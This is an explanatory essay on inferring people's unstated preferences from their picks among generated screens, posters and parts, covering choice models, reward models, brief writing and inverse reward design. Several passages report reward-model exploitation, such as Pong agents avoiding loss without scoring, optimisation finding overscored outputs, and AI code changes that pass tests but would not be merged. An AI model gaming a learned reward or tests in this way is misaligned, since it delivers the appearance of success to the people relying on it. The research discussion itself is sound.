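# Learning a Person's Implicit Preferences from Their Choices Among Generated Outputs

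## What can be learned from the outputs a person picks

Generative systems are software that produces new images, texts, screens or mechanical parts on request. People who use them often get several versions and keep one. Each pick is a small piece of evidence about what the person wants, including things they left out of the request. Researchers in machine learning and human–computer interaction collect these picks, fit statistical models to them, and use the models to generate better versions the next time.

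A designer adding a teacher's profile page to a learning app might ask for a name, a photo, a list of courses and a rating, and receive eight screens that all contain them. She might then reject seven and be able to explain only some of those rejections. In *GUIDE*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) put twelve interface designers in nearly this position. Each described a screen, received eight candidates, chose one and edited it. One participant asked for a rating on a teacher's profile, then compared candidates by how the rating looked, for instance as filled stars or as a bar graph, which the prompt had not specified.

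The generator is the software that makes the screens. Each screen is an output, and the eight together form the choice set. The requirement for a rating is an explicit constraint because the designer stated it and anyone can check a screen against it. A leaning towards stars is an implicit preference because it affects her pick although she never stated it. Her standards are the criteria she would endorse on reflection for judging the page. A single pick may depart from them, for example because she is tired or picks the screen that needs the least fixing.

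Utility is a number for how much the designer values an output, and differences in utility predict her choices. An embedding is the list of numbers a neural network uses to represent a screen. Similar screens have similar embeddings, so a model can apply what it has learned to screens she has never seen. A reward model is trained to score outputs in place of her judgement. To test it, a researcher leaves some of the designer's choices out of the training data and measures the share that the model predicts correctly. This share is called held-out accuracy, and guessing between pairs of outputs gives 50%.

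### From handwriting samples to learned rewards

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone showed how to use paired comparisons to place handwriting specimens or children's drawings on a scale of excellence, although excellence has no physical unit. A person who sees the same pair twice may answer differently, so Thurstone treated the impression each specimen makes as a quantity that fluctuates around a typical value. The share of comparisons in which a person picks A over B then shows how far apart the two typical values are.

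Thurstone's simplest version of the method assumes that impressions of every specimen vary equally. If a judge prefers A to B in 76% of comparisons, *x* is the point on the standard normal curve below which 76% of cases fall, about 0.71. The distance between A and B is 1.41 times *x*, or about one unit, where a unit is the standard deviation of the impressions a single specimen makes. If the judge prefers A half the time, the distance is zero. The method can estimate the distance only when the judge is inconsistent, because a judge who always preferred A would reveal the order of the two specimens but not the size of the gap. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone later called the unit "frankly subjective" but pointed out that the method still allows formal checks of internal consistency.

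Thurstone's law applied in the first place to one person who judges each pair many times. He thought it safe to extend it to a group only if the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". People who judge interfaces are split in just that way. Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, had 20 people judge the same 600 pairs of generated phone screens. Two raters agreed on 62.4% of pairs on average, and Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, came to 0.25. Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025), in *DesignPref*, had already traced much of the disagreement on these same 12,000 judgements to opposite tastes: dense or sparse layouts, light or dark themes, decorative pictures or plain utility. One scale for all twenty raters averages over people who want contrary things.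 (The three researchers described the raters as professional designers in 2025 and as a group of varied experience in 2026, so some of the disagreement may come from training rather than taste.)

Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference to economics in 1938. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left that consumer better off. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the first. Her purchases are consistent if she never makes the opposite choice while both are affordable. Samuelson hoped to do without utility altogether, but in 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proved that revealed preference theory is logically equivalent to ordinal utility theory, in which utilities rank baskets without measuring how strongly one is preferred to another. Most economists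 consider that proof the completion of the programme, according to Stanley Wong's *Foundations of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory* (2006), though it kept utility in the theory, now supported by observed choices. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, cautions that the name covers several sharply different theories.

Samuelson's theory requires consistent choices, so a shopper who picks one item over another and later reverses that choice violates it. Thurstone expected such reversals and used them for measurement. Models of choice among generated outputs generally treat reversals as Thurstone did, but call the quantity they estimate "utility", as economists do.

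Both men took the objects of choice as given, whereas interactive evolution uses each pick to make new ones. A program shows a set of pictures, a person selects the ones worth keeping, and the program produces altered copies and crosses of them as the next set. Picbreeder, which Jimmy Secretan and colleagues presented in 2008, let people evolve pictures together online. Nobody has to write down a goal, but a basic system of this kind builds no model of the person, so somebody has to keep choosing for as long as the search runs. Alvarez and Font (2020), in *Learning the Designer's Preferences to Drive Evolution*, argue that repeated requests for a pick tire the user and stall the search. They trained a small neural network on designers' picks in a tool for editing game dungeons, so that the network could rate new rooms in the background. Whenever a designer adopted a suggested room, the program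 gave that room a preference value of 1.0 and its neighbours on the suggestion grid 0.2 less for every step away. Fifteen game-design students built 105 rooms with the tool but adopted suggestions only 43 times, too few for Alvarez and Font to draw firm conclusions.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that a model of human judgement could provide most of the feedback needed to train an agent. The aim was to teach agents in Atari games and simulated robots behaviour that people can recognise but not necessarily demonstrate. A person watched two clips of one or two seconds each and indicated the better one. From these comparisons a neural network, the reward model, learned to score behaviour, using the Bradley–Terry model to turn a difference in score into a probability of being picked. A second network learned to act in ways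 that get high predicted scores. With 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips and land upright. In the main experiments people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did, and the reward model supplied the rest. Similarly, in systems that learn from a designer's picks, the designer judges a small share of the outputs and a learned model scores the others.

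### How a generated screen differs from a coat in a shop

A retailer can learn a good deal by counting who bought what, because its stock is limited and many customers buy the same coat. Generated outputs rarely recur, as Peng and colleagues point out, so a count of past picks can't directly show which of the next eight screens a person will prefer. A model has to use the properties of the outputs instead, which is why embeddings matter so much.

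The supply of outputs is also unlimited, so a pick shows only that the person preferred that output to the others shown. A designer who picks one screen from eight might have much preferred a ninth. A shopper who dislikes every coat can leave without buying, and the shopkeeper learns that none of them appealed. A system that requires a pick loses this information, because its log looks the same whether a designer chose the best of eight good screens or the least bad of eight poor ones. However, the log does record every rejected alternative, whereas an economist who sees only a purchase has to guess what else the buyer considered.

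A person choosing among generated outputs can pick only from what the program shows, and earlier picks affect what it shows later. In Lee and colleagues' system, each round has eight candidate screens, two from each of four versions of a written style guide. When the designer picks a screen, the version that produced it becomes the basis for the next round, and the finished screen joins the reference examples. Suppose a designer picks a dark screen in the first round because its layout is clear. The second round may well contain more dark screens. She will then be choosing among dark screens, so her next pick will seem to confirm that she likes them.

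The largest difference is in how the fitted model is used. Economists mostly use one to predict demand for existing goods. Here the model picks or shapes outputs that nobody has judged, and any search for high scores will tend to find outputs that the model scores too highly. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true goal. On the game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, which led to endless volleys. The researchers addressed this by continuing to ask for comparisons as the agent's behaviour changed. Someone who fits a model to a designer's first eight screens and then uses it for a month without new comparisons takes the same risk.

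### Predicting the pick, pleasing the person, recovering the standards

Reports of success in this field can refer to any of three achievements, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

The ability to predict a person's next pick is the easiest to measure. After several rounds of feedback, the scoring model of Lee and colleagues ranked the chosen screen above a rejected one in 64.7% of pairs. That test used a different set of screens each round. When they scored every version of the model on one common set, the final figure was 59.6%. Both figures are for pairs, and picking the winner from eight is harder because guessing succeeds only one time in eight. A model can also predict a person's held-out choices from other people's judgements. Peng and colleagues built a model on such judgements, and it predicted 61.12% of a new person's choices before that person had answered any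 questions. Eight answers raised this to 62.05%, so nearly all of the model's success over guessing came from tastes that the raters shared.

A mediocre predictor of a person's choices may still be good enough to find an output they like, because the generator can supply many candidates and the model needs to find only one good one. In a second study by Peng and colleagues, twelve new users each made eight comparisons and then judged newly generated screens. The screens selected by the researchers' model won 60.35% of comparisons against three alternatives. One alternative was a multimodal language model that chose from the same 16 candidates using the user's written description of their own taste, and its selections won 50.9% of their comparisons. These results are decent evidence that the method produces screens people like, but poor evidence that the eight picks were the reason, since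 no alternative used the same model without them.

Lee and colleagues also ran a blind comparison, in which designers chose the adapted generator's screen over the original's in 61.5% of 239 decisive cases. The designers were asked which screen better fitted the app's design identity, which they could answer without liking either screen.

Neither kind of result establishes that a model has recovered the person's standards. In interviews after the *GUIDE* sessions, three of the twelve participants mentioned the work a candidate would need after selection. A designer could pick a screen with the wrong background colour because one change would fix it. A model that learns from this pick will count the wrong colour as acceptable, and it may keep predicting correctly as long as the designer keeps choosing what is easy to fix. Adopting a suggested room was likewise a weaker sign of preference than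 Alvarez and Font had expected, because their designers treated the rooms as an intermediate step in shaping a design. A person's standards can also change. Several *GUIDE* participants reported that the candidates gave them ideas they had not considered before, so some of the standards a model is supposed to recover may not have existed when the session began.

A model can predict a person's picks without capturing her standards, and the difference may not show until the outputs change. If every light-coloured screen our designer has seen was also sparse, a model that predicts her picks from the light colour and one that predicts them from the sparse layout will have the same held-out accuracy. When the generator then produces a light, crowded screen, the first model scores it high and the second scores it low, and nothing in the record shows which is right. Someone who needs one good screen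 this afternoon can ignore this problem, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants the system to make screens for months without the designer looking at each one.

The work starts with the brief, which should include everything the person can state and check, so that only the rest has to be learned from their picks. Seven of the twelve *GUIDE* participants first checked whether a candidate contained what they had asked for, so the model may have learned little beyond the prompt from some of their picks. The builder next settles on a choice model, the formula that links the utilities of the outputs shown to the probability of each pick. The builder then decides which outputs to show and how to ask, collects choices, and fits a model to them. Before relying on that model, the builder looks for choices that the person made for reasons unrelated to what they value. The builder should use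 the model to steer the generator only after this check, and should test the result on choices and outputs not used in the fitting. Steering produces kinds of output that the person has not yet judged, so in practice the later steps repeat.

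## Finding what the written brief leaves out

The brief is the written request a person gives the generator. A program can check a screen for all four items in our designer's brief for the teacher's page, but the designer will still reject many of the screens that pass. Comparing the screens that pass with those she would accept shows how much the brief leaves out, and she can do this before anyone fits a model to her choices.

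### Two distributions over the same outputs

Write *p*(*y*) for the probability that the generator produces output *y* in response to the brief. Let *c*(*y*) be 1 if *y* meets every explicit constraint and 0 if it does not, and let *a*(*y*) be the probability that the person would accept *y*. Discarding the outputs that fail gives one distribution, and weighting all outputs by acceptance gives another:

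Passing outputs: *p*(*y*) × *c*(*y*) / *C*, where *C* is the share of all outputs that pass.

Accepted outputs: *p*(*y*) × *a*(*y*) / *A*, where *A* is the share of all outputs that the person would accept.

The gap is the difference between these two distributions. Among passing outputs *c*(*y*) is always 1, so dividing the second formula by the first leaves *a*(*y*) times a constant. Two passing screens differ in that ratio only if the designer is more likely to accept one than the other. The checker passes both, so running it on more screens would not reveal that difference.

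Suppose that 900 of 1,000 screens pass every stated constraint, and that the designer would accept 90 of those and none of the other 100. A passing screen then has a 10% chance of suiting her, compared with 9% for a screen drawn at random from all 1,000, so the checklist improves her chances by only one percentage point. If the system shows her eight passing screens, there is a 43% chance that she would accept none of them. In information theory, the gap between what the brief specifies and what she wants is the base-2 logarithm of *C*/*A*, which here is the logarithm of 10, or about 3.3 bits. This means someone would have to halve the pool of passing screens a little more than three times to get down to the ones she wants.

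The same thing happens with mechanical parts. Engineers draw a part as a sketch of lines and circles, tied together by rules such as "parallel" or "equal length". A solver can check whether the sketch is fully constrained, meaning that no line or circle can move. Casey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Constraint Generation with Design Intent in Parametric CAD*, trained a model on the solver's results and raised the share of fully constrained sketches from 8.9% to 93%. They describe this as only a prerequisite for preserving design intent, which is how the engineer expects the sketch to behave when someone alters it. For example, a square is fully constrained if its width and height are each fixed at 40 mm, or if its width is fixed at 40 mm and its height is set equal to its width, but only the second version stays square when the engineer changes the width to 50 mm.

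### Measuring the gap before fitting a model

Software has supplied a good example of such a measurement. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark on which AI agents repair reported faults in open-source programs and automated tests grade the repairs. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three of these programs reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before, and would have accepted only 68% of those. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by 68%. Even after this correction the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the tests' pass rate, and they would have turned away roughly half of the changes that passed. The agents date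 from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their work, so today's gap may be a different size. But the method carries over to posters and screens with few changes:

1. Turn the brief into checks, and try each check on a few outputs that someone has already judged by hand.
2. Generate several hundred outputs with one fixed version of the generator and run the checks on all of them.
3. Draw about 100 passing outputs at random, and add 20 failing ones and 20 finished designs that the person accepted on earlier projects.
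4. Show these one at a time in random order, without the checker's verdicts. Ask whether the person would use each one as it stands and, if not, the main reason.
5. Divide the acceptance rate for passing outputs by the acceptance rate for the earlier designs.

She has to be asked whether she would accept an output, because a pick from eight shows only that she preferred it to the other seven. If she accepts 10 of 100 passing screens, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 17%. If she accepts 2 of 20, it runs from 3% to 30%, which shows that the gap is large but is too wide to show whether a better brief has narrowed it. The division in the last step is also rough, because it assumes that she wrongly rejects good new screens as often as good old ones and never accepts a bad one by mistake. She may also recognise her old work, a problem that METR acknowledges for its own baseline.

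Showing the designer outputs that failed the checks helps reveal a bad checker. METR had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 faults, and found valid changes for only one fault. If our designer accepts many screens that failed the checks, either a check is broken or she stated a requirement she doesn't really hold.

Broken checks are a danger when the checker is a language model. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took graded answers to health questions and reversed the meaning of the criterion while leaving the answer unchanged. A judge that applied the criterion should have reversed its verdict every time, but the judge tested did so for only 16.8% of answers written by one model and 32.2% of those written by another. Some language-model checkers do much better. The one in *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) had 95.6% agreement with human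 judgements on a sample. The builder can run the reversal test in an afternoon, and should do so before blaming the gap on the designer's taste.

### Why people reject outputs that pass

The simplest cause is an omitted criterion. Yang and colleagues give the example of a travel assistant whose instructions never mention visas, so it can plan a week in China for a customer who won't be allowed to enter. To see how often omissions matter, they collected 60 requirements for three writing tasks and wrote prompts that each contained half of the requirements for a task. The models satisfied a requirement 22.6% less often on average when the prompt left it out. In 41.1% of cases, though, they met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did so more often for format requirements, such as opening with a summary (70.7% of cases), than for requirements that apply only in certain situations,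 such as a weather warning (22.9%). A person writing a brief is also likely to overlook situations that seldom arise.

A brief can also include every relevant criterion but give one of them the wrong weight. Suppose the designer asks for all the teacher's courses on the first screen and a photo above a minimum size. For a teacher with fourteen courses, the generator fits everything in by shrinking the photo to the minimum. The screen passes every check, but the designer would gladly have moved four courses to a second screen to keep the photo large. In the measurement above, an omitted criterion leads her to reject screens that pass. A criterion with too much weight also leads her to accept some that fail, here the ones with ten courses and a large photo. *Rubricon* (2026), a system that writes grading criteria for language models, gives each criterion an importance label that sets its weight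 in the total score. Such labels help only if the person can say how many courses a bigger photo is worth, and most people have never had to work that out.

People can't write down some of their criteria, and may not even have them, until they see outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues named this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They built a tool that suggests criteria for judging a language model's outputs, asks the user to mark some outputs good or bad, and then chooses automated checks that agree with those marks. Nine practitioners with experience building language-model products each used it for up to 40 minutes. Eight used the supplied task, in which a model had to extract up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and describe them.

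As they graded, participants added criteria when they met a new kind of bad output and reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two began by failing any answer that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how the answers varied, both wanted to require only that most of the entries be proper nouns. Another had ruled out hashtags, then noticed that some answers listed "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike", and was no longer sure what the rule meant. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said. One participant twice marked an output bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks, so a person's criteria can change even when their grades look consistent.

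Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to whatever the model produced. They compare this to courts, which refine their standards as new cases arrive. This is plausible, but we can't tell from a single 40-minute session whether a designer's criteria settle after a month. The study shows that drift happens among experienced people on a simple task, but not how much of the gap drift explains or whether people discover these criteria or construct them as they choose.

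Later work has followed judgements over longer periods. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examines votes on pairs of answers from language models that did not change during the period. The share of voters who called both answers bad rose significantly in pairs that included seventeen of the eighteen models, and the average rise across all eighteen was 1.4 percentage points a month. Anyone tracking one of those models alone would have concluded that it was getting worse. When the researchers subtracted the monthly trend in pairs that did not include the model, the average rise shrank to 0.19 points. These votes come from a crowd, so they don't show that any one person became harder to please, but the same correction works for one person. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) uses it in a study of research ideas. The researchers tuned a system to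 one wave of human ratings, then used control ideas to separate a change in the raters from a change in the ideas.

Our designer could set aside twenty screens and judge them again every month. If she accepts fewer of them than before, her standards have changed. If she accepts as many as before but rejects more of the new screens, the generator has probably changed, or the requests have become harder.

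### When another sentence is cheaper than a model

Her reasons for rejecting screens can show what to add to the brief. Of the 900 screens that pass, she would accept 90. If 500 of the 810 she rejects have a photo she finds too small, she can add a larger minimum size to the brief, which takes her a minute. If all the screens she likes meet that minimum, 400 screens now pass and she would accept 90 of them, or 22.5%. The chance that a set of eight contains at least one acceptable screen rises from 57% to 87%. By comparison, in the study of phone screens by Peng and colleagues, eight answers from a new person improved the prediction of that person's choices by less than one percentage point.

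A requirement belongs in the brief if the person can name it, someone can check it, and it applies to most of what the generator will make. Stating it also protects against changes in the generator. When Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models, the rate at which the models met a requirement was almost twice as likely to drop by more than 20% if the prompt left that requirement unstated. After one minor update to GPT-4o, for example, the model became 48% less likely to produce skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it.

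But in the same study, performance on stated requirements fell by as much as 19% as the list grew from one to nineteen. The models were from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may handle long lists better. Still, it seems sensible with any generator to leave out requirements it reliably meets when they are unstated. An automated method for choosing which requirements to state shortened prompts by 43%, and Yang and colleagues report that it and a related method improved accuracy by 4.8% on average.

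Software can also search for missing criteria. *Rubricon* generates answers designed to satisfy the current criteria, looks for defects in them, and turns each defect into a new criterion. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives two examples of the kind of failure this targets: a factual error that gets through because no criterion covers it, and a wrong answer that passes because a criterion is too vague. But a program can find only defects that it can recognise. It may detect that a rating has no number beside it, but it can't detect that this designer dislikes bar graphs, so she has to look at screens to find that out. In the study by Shankar and colleagues, one participant who had chosen criteria before grading anything thought the tool should make everyone look at twenty examples first, which is good advice for anyone writing a brief.

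After a round or two of this, the brief will still leave out whatever she can't name, can't trade off in advance, or hasn't encountered yet. Learning from her choices then starts to be worth the effort, particularly if she will use the generator for months. If she only needs one poster, she should probably just generate another eight options.

### Filling the space inside the constraints

A generator can combine a model of unstated preferences with the stated constraints. Jacobson and Xue (2023), in *Integrating Symbolic Reasoning into Neural Generative Models for Design Generation*, built SPRING, a system that adds furniture and appliances to pictures of rooms. The user states rules such as "the toaster is left of the oven". A neural network supplies the rest, for instance that toasters sit on counters.

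SPRING places each object in a box defined by four numbers: horizontal position, vertical position, width and height. Each number starts with a range from 0 to 1,000, in thousandths of the picture's size. The network then narrows the range step by step, each time choosing the lower half, the upper half or the exact midpoint. It gives each decision a probability, *Q*. The probability of a whole layout is the product of *Q* over all the decisions that lead to it, and Jacobson and Xue call the resulting distribution over layouts the implicit preference distribution.

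A search procedure checks the rules along the way. If a decision can lead only to layouts that break a rule, the procedure sets its probability to zero. It then divides the probabilities of the remaining decisions by 1 − *F*, where *F* is the total probability it removed. In Jacobson and Xue's example, the network assigns a probability of 0.2 to the lower half of a range, 0.3 to the midpoint and 0.5 to the upper half, but the midpoint would break a rule. Dividing the other two probabilities by 0.7 gives 0.286 and 0.714. When the search reaches a dead end, it backs up and tries another path, and if every path fails, it reports that no solution exists.

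Because this rescaling happens one decision at a time, the result differs slightly from the distribution of passing outputs defined earlier. Suppose the network is equally likely to put a toaster in the left or right half of the picture. Every layout with the toaster on the right obeys the rules, but on the left, layouts that obey them have only a tenth of the probability. Discarding the bad layouts and keeping the others in proportion would put the toaster on the right ten times out of eleven. SPRING puts it there only half the time, because the left half still contains some permitted layouts. SPRING never breaks a rule, but tight rules can distort the preferences it has learned.

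In a test with 20 room designs, each with three objects and four rules, SPRING satisfied every positional rule that could be judged, while the image generator Stable Diffusion satisfied half. SPRING was less reliable at producing the right objects (77%, against 63% for Stable Diffusion), because its guarantee covers only the boxes where objects go, and a separate image model has to paint the objects. To test the learned preferences, Jacobson and Xue planted hidden biases in artificial data. In the hardest of three scenarios, SPRING followed these biases 87.5% of the time, compared with 72.3% for a neural method with a constraint layer.

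These may not be anyone's implicit preferences. The network learned by restoring objects that the researchers had erased from online photographs, so it models what is typical in photographs of rooms. In the notation above, SPRING has a better *p*(*y*) and a reliable *c*(*y*), but no *a*(*y*) for the person who will live with the kitchen. She also needs to check how the stated rules are applied. Jacobson and Xue point out that a request for one object to be wider than another can produce a difference of one thousandth of the picture's width, and they let the user look at the result and tighten the rule.

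### Reading the brief as evidence

SPRING takes the user's rules literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed treating a stated objective as evidence about the true one. In their example, a designer named Alice rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and for keeping to dirt paths instead of grass. She never thinks of lava, because there was none where she tested the robot. A robot that takes her objective literally may drive through lava to reach the target. A more careful robot would reason that Alice would have written the same objective whether or not she minded lava, so her objective is no evidence either way. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly assumes that the true objective is too complex to write down exactly and that the agent has to work with an approximation.

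Let *w* be the weights in a person's true standards, *b* the brief she wrote, and *M* the situation she had in mind when she wrote it. Let *φ*(*b*) be the average features of what the generator would produce in *M* if it followed *b* literally. The value of those outputs to her is *w*·*φ*(*b*), the sum of each feature multiplied by its true weight. The method assumes that she is more likely to write a brief the better its results would have been in *M*. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible set of true weights:

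P(*w* | *b*, *M*) ∝ P(*w*) × exp(*β* *w*·*φ*(*b*)) / *Z*(*w*)

P(*w*) is the probability of those weights before anyone reads the brief. *β* measures how good she is at writing briefs, and when it is zero the brief carries no information. *Z*(*w*) sums the exponential term over every brief she might have written, so the result depends on how well her brief would have served those weights compared with the alternatives.

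To apply the formula to an invented case, suppose our designer has one of two sets of standards, which we start by thinking equally likely, and set *β* to 1. Both sets give +1 for a clear layout. The tolerant set ignores the background, while the strict set subtracts 3 for a dark one. She chooses to write "clear" rather than "clear and light". If the generator she knew made only light screens, both briefs would have given the same results, so her choice is not evidence either way and the strict set stays at 50%. Now suppose that half the screens she used to get for "clear" were dark. A tolerant designer would still be equally likely to write either brief. For a strict one, "clear" is worth −0.5 on average and "clear and light" is worth 1, so she would write "clear" only 18% of the time. The probability of the strict set therefore drops to 27%. Her not mentioning the background is evidence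 of tolerance only if she had dark screens in mind when she wrote.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues inferred a range of possible weights and had the robot plan for the worst of them. In small simulated worlds, it avoided lava that a robot following the stated objective literally drove into, but it did less well when a classifier first assigned every patch of ground to one of the known types. The researchers either drew the stated objective at random or wrote it themselves, so the results don't show how well the method works with other people's briefs. They also concede that planning for the worst makes a robot avoid unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold. This is a serious drawback in design, where people often use a generator because they hope to see something they hadn't imagined. Asking the designer about the dark screen would be better than suppressing it, and Hadfield-Menell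 and colleagues expected follow-up questions to be the key to using their method.

The other difficulty is knowing what to put into the formula. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) sets out, the method requires the set of objectives the designer chose from and a model of how the agent would respond to each. A robot engineer who adjusts four numbers can specify that set, but nobody can list all the sentences a designer might have written. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) at least makes objectives easier to write. The designer writes a separate objective for each situation, and the method multiplies the evidence from them together, assuming that each objective depends only on her true standards and that situation. Someone briefing a screen generator could likewise write one brief for a teacher with two courses and another for a teacher with forty, instead of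 one brief for both.

### Working backwards from accepted designs

The designs engineers have already approved are often better evidence than the brief. Ordinary optimisation searches for the best design under a given objective and constraints, whereas inverse optimisation starts from accepted designs and searches for an objective, or for missing constraints, that would have made those designs the best available. In *Generative Optimization*, Regenwetter, Picard and colleagues (2024) see inferring objectives and constraints as one of three main ways to combine generative AI with engineering optimisation. They note that generative models can pick up unstated requirements from existing designs but may break hard constraints while doing so.

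In an invented example, a brief asks for the lightest bracket that will carry a given load. The engineer approves one that weighs 140 grams and takes 10 minutes to machine. Two other brackets would have carried the load, one at 120 grams and 14 minutes and one at 170 grams and 6 minutes. Weight alone can't explain her decision, since she passed over a lighter part. If she was minimising weight plus *k* times machining time, choosing the approved bracket over the lighter one requires 140 + 10*k* to be at most 120 + 14*k*, so *k* is at least 5. Choosing it over the heavier one requires 140 + 10*k* to be at most 170 + 6*k*, so *k* is at most 7.5. Under that assumption, we can infer from this one approval that she values a minute of machining at between 5 and 7.5 grams, which she may never have put into words.

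With more designs and features, each approval adds more inequalities like these. People are inconsistent, so the inequalities will eventually contradict each other. The method therefore allows each one some error and looks for weights that keep the total error small. It also has to fix the scale of the weights in advance, since weights of zero would make every design equally good and satisfy every inequality.

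The answer depends on what the analyst thought to include. Perhaps the engineer doesn't care about machining time at all, and rejected the 120-gram bracket because one wall was too thin and the other because it was too bulky. This would explain both rejections just as well, but it would lead to a different design for the next bracket. Showing the engineer a light, thin-walled part that is quick to machine would help to tell which explanation is right, because the engineer should like it if machining time was the problem and reject it if the thin wall was.

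Inverse optimisation in this form also assumes that the approved bracket was the best of all those that met the brief, but the engineer may have looked at only three. With generated screens, we can safely infer only the inequalities between the screen a person picked and the ones she saw beside it, and even these hold only with some probability.

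## Turning a choice into evidence about preferences

A person's choice is evidence about their standards to the extent that it is more likely under some standards than others. To use this evidence, we need a choice model. The usual models start from random utility, Thurstone's idea that an impression is a stable value plus noise.

### Value plus noise

The model treats our designer's impression of output *y* as *u*(*y*) + *ε*(*y*), where *u*(*y*) is her utility for the output and *ε*(*y*) is noise. The noise covers everything else that affects her judgement on this occasion, such as her mood or a detail she happens to notice. She picks the output that makes the strongest impression, so she picks A over B unless *ε*(B) exceeds *ε*(A) by more than *u*(A) − *u*(B).

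How often that happens depends on the distribution of the noise. Thurstone used the normal distribution, which works well for pairs. It gives no convenient formula for three or more options (McFadden, *Quantal Choice Analysis*, 1976). Most later models assume Gumbel noise, which has a single peak and a longer tail on the high side. The probability that Gumbel noise falls below *t* is exp(−exp(−*t*)).

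Suppose the noise on A comes out at *t*. A rival *k* loses to A if its own noise is below *t* + *u*(A) − *u*(*k*), which has probability exp(−exp(−*t*) × exp(*u*(*k*) − *u*(A))). The noise on each output is independent of the rest, so we multiply these probabilities together for all the rivals, and then by the density of A's noise at *t*, which is exp(−*t*) × exp(−exp(−*t*)). The product is exp(−*t*) × exp(−*S* exp(−*t*)), where *S* is the sum of exp(*u*(*k*) − *u*(A)) over every output shown, including A. Integrating over all values of *t* gives 1/*S*, or

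P(A) = exp(*u*(A)) / Σ exp(*u*(*k*))

This is the softmax formula, which economists call multinomial logit. With only two outputs it becomes the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*u*(A) − *u*(B))))

When two outputs have equal utility, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. The better one's chance rises to 73% when the difference in utility is 1, 88% when it is 2 and 95% when it is 3. For pairs, switching from normal to Gumbel noise makes little difference. If a judge prefers A to B 76% of the time, A and B are one standard deviation of noise apart on Thurstone's scale, and about 0.9 standard deviations apart with Gumbel noise.

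According to McFadden, if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every output, only Gumbel noise leads to softmax. Several arguments support using softmax. Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, points out that Gumbel distributions arise when a quantity is the largest of many, as it would be if people judged each option by its best case. The psychologist Duncan Luce reached the same formula in 1959 from an axiom about how choices change when new options appear. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, suppose we know only how far a person's picks fall short of the best option on average. Softmax has the highest entropy of all the choice rules with that shortfall, so it adds no further assumptions. These are reasons to start with softmax when we know little about how a designer chooses, but they are not evidence that she chooses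 this way.

### Two explanations for one poster

To apply the formula, we need to connect utility to something we can measure. The simplest way is a weighted sum like the one used to read the brief, *u*(*y*) = *w*·*φ*(*y*), where *φ*(*y*) now lists the features of a single output. Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026) use this form in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* to learn a person's taste in generated images, with embeddings as the features. The features can include transformed measurements, so a weighted sum can also represent preferences that aren't linear in the original measurements. For example, if the features include both density and its square, the model can represent someone who likes posters of medium density.

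Suppose our designer is choosing between posters that differ in two features, density and contrast, and we have two hypotheses about the weights she gives them, in that order. Under the contrast hypothesis, her weights are (0, 2), so she likes high contrast and doesn't care about density. Under the sparseness hypothesis, they are (−2, 0), so she dislikes dense posters and doesn't care about contrast.

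Poster A exceeds poster B by 0.5 on both features. Under the contrast hypothesis, A's utility is 1 higher than B's, so she picks A with probability 0.731. Under the sparseness hypothesis, A's utility is 1 lower, so she picks A with probability 0.269. If we initially thought the hypotheses equally likely and she picks A, Bayes' rule gives the contrast hypothesis a probability of 0.731/(0.731 + 0.269), or 73%.

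For a series of picks, we multiply the probabilities. If she picked *y*₁ from the first choice set, *y*₂ from the second and so on, the likelihood of the series is

L(*w*) = Π exp(*w*·*φ*(*y*ᵢ)) / Σ exp(*w*·*φ*(*k*))

where the product runs over the picks and each sum runs over the outputs in that pick's choice set. Each pick of the denser, higher-contrast poster multiplies the odds in favour of the contrast hypothesis by 2.72. Three such picks multiply them by about 20, which moves even odds to 95%. Two picks of A and one of B leave them at 73%, because the pick of B cancels one of the others.

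Multiplying assumes that the noise in each choice is independent. If we showed the designer the same two posters three times in a minute, she would remember her answer. Whatever drew her to A the first time, perhaps an illustration that neither feature measures, would also draw her again, so we would be counting one piece of evidence three times. Reaching 95% therefore requires three different pairs of posters with the same differences in density and contrast.

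Now suppose that A is less dense than B by 0.5 and higher in contrast by 0.5. A scores 1 higher than B under both hypotheses, because of its contrast under the contrast hypothesis and because of its lower density under the sparseness hypothesis. Both therefore predict that she will pick A with probability 0.731. Her choice doesn't change the odds between the two hypotheses, and neither would a hundred more choices between pairs with the same differences.

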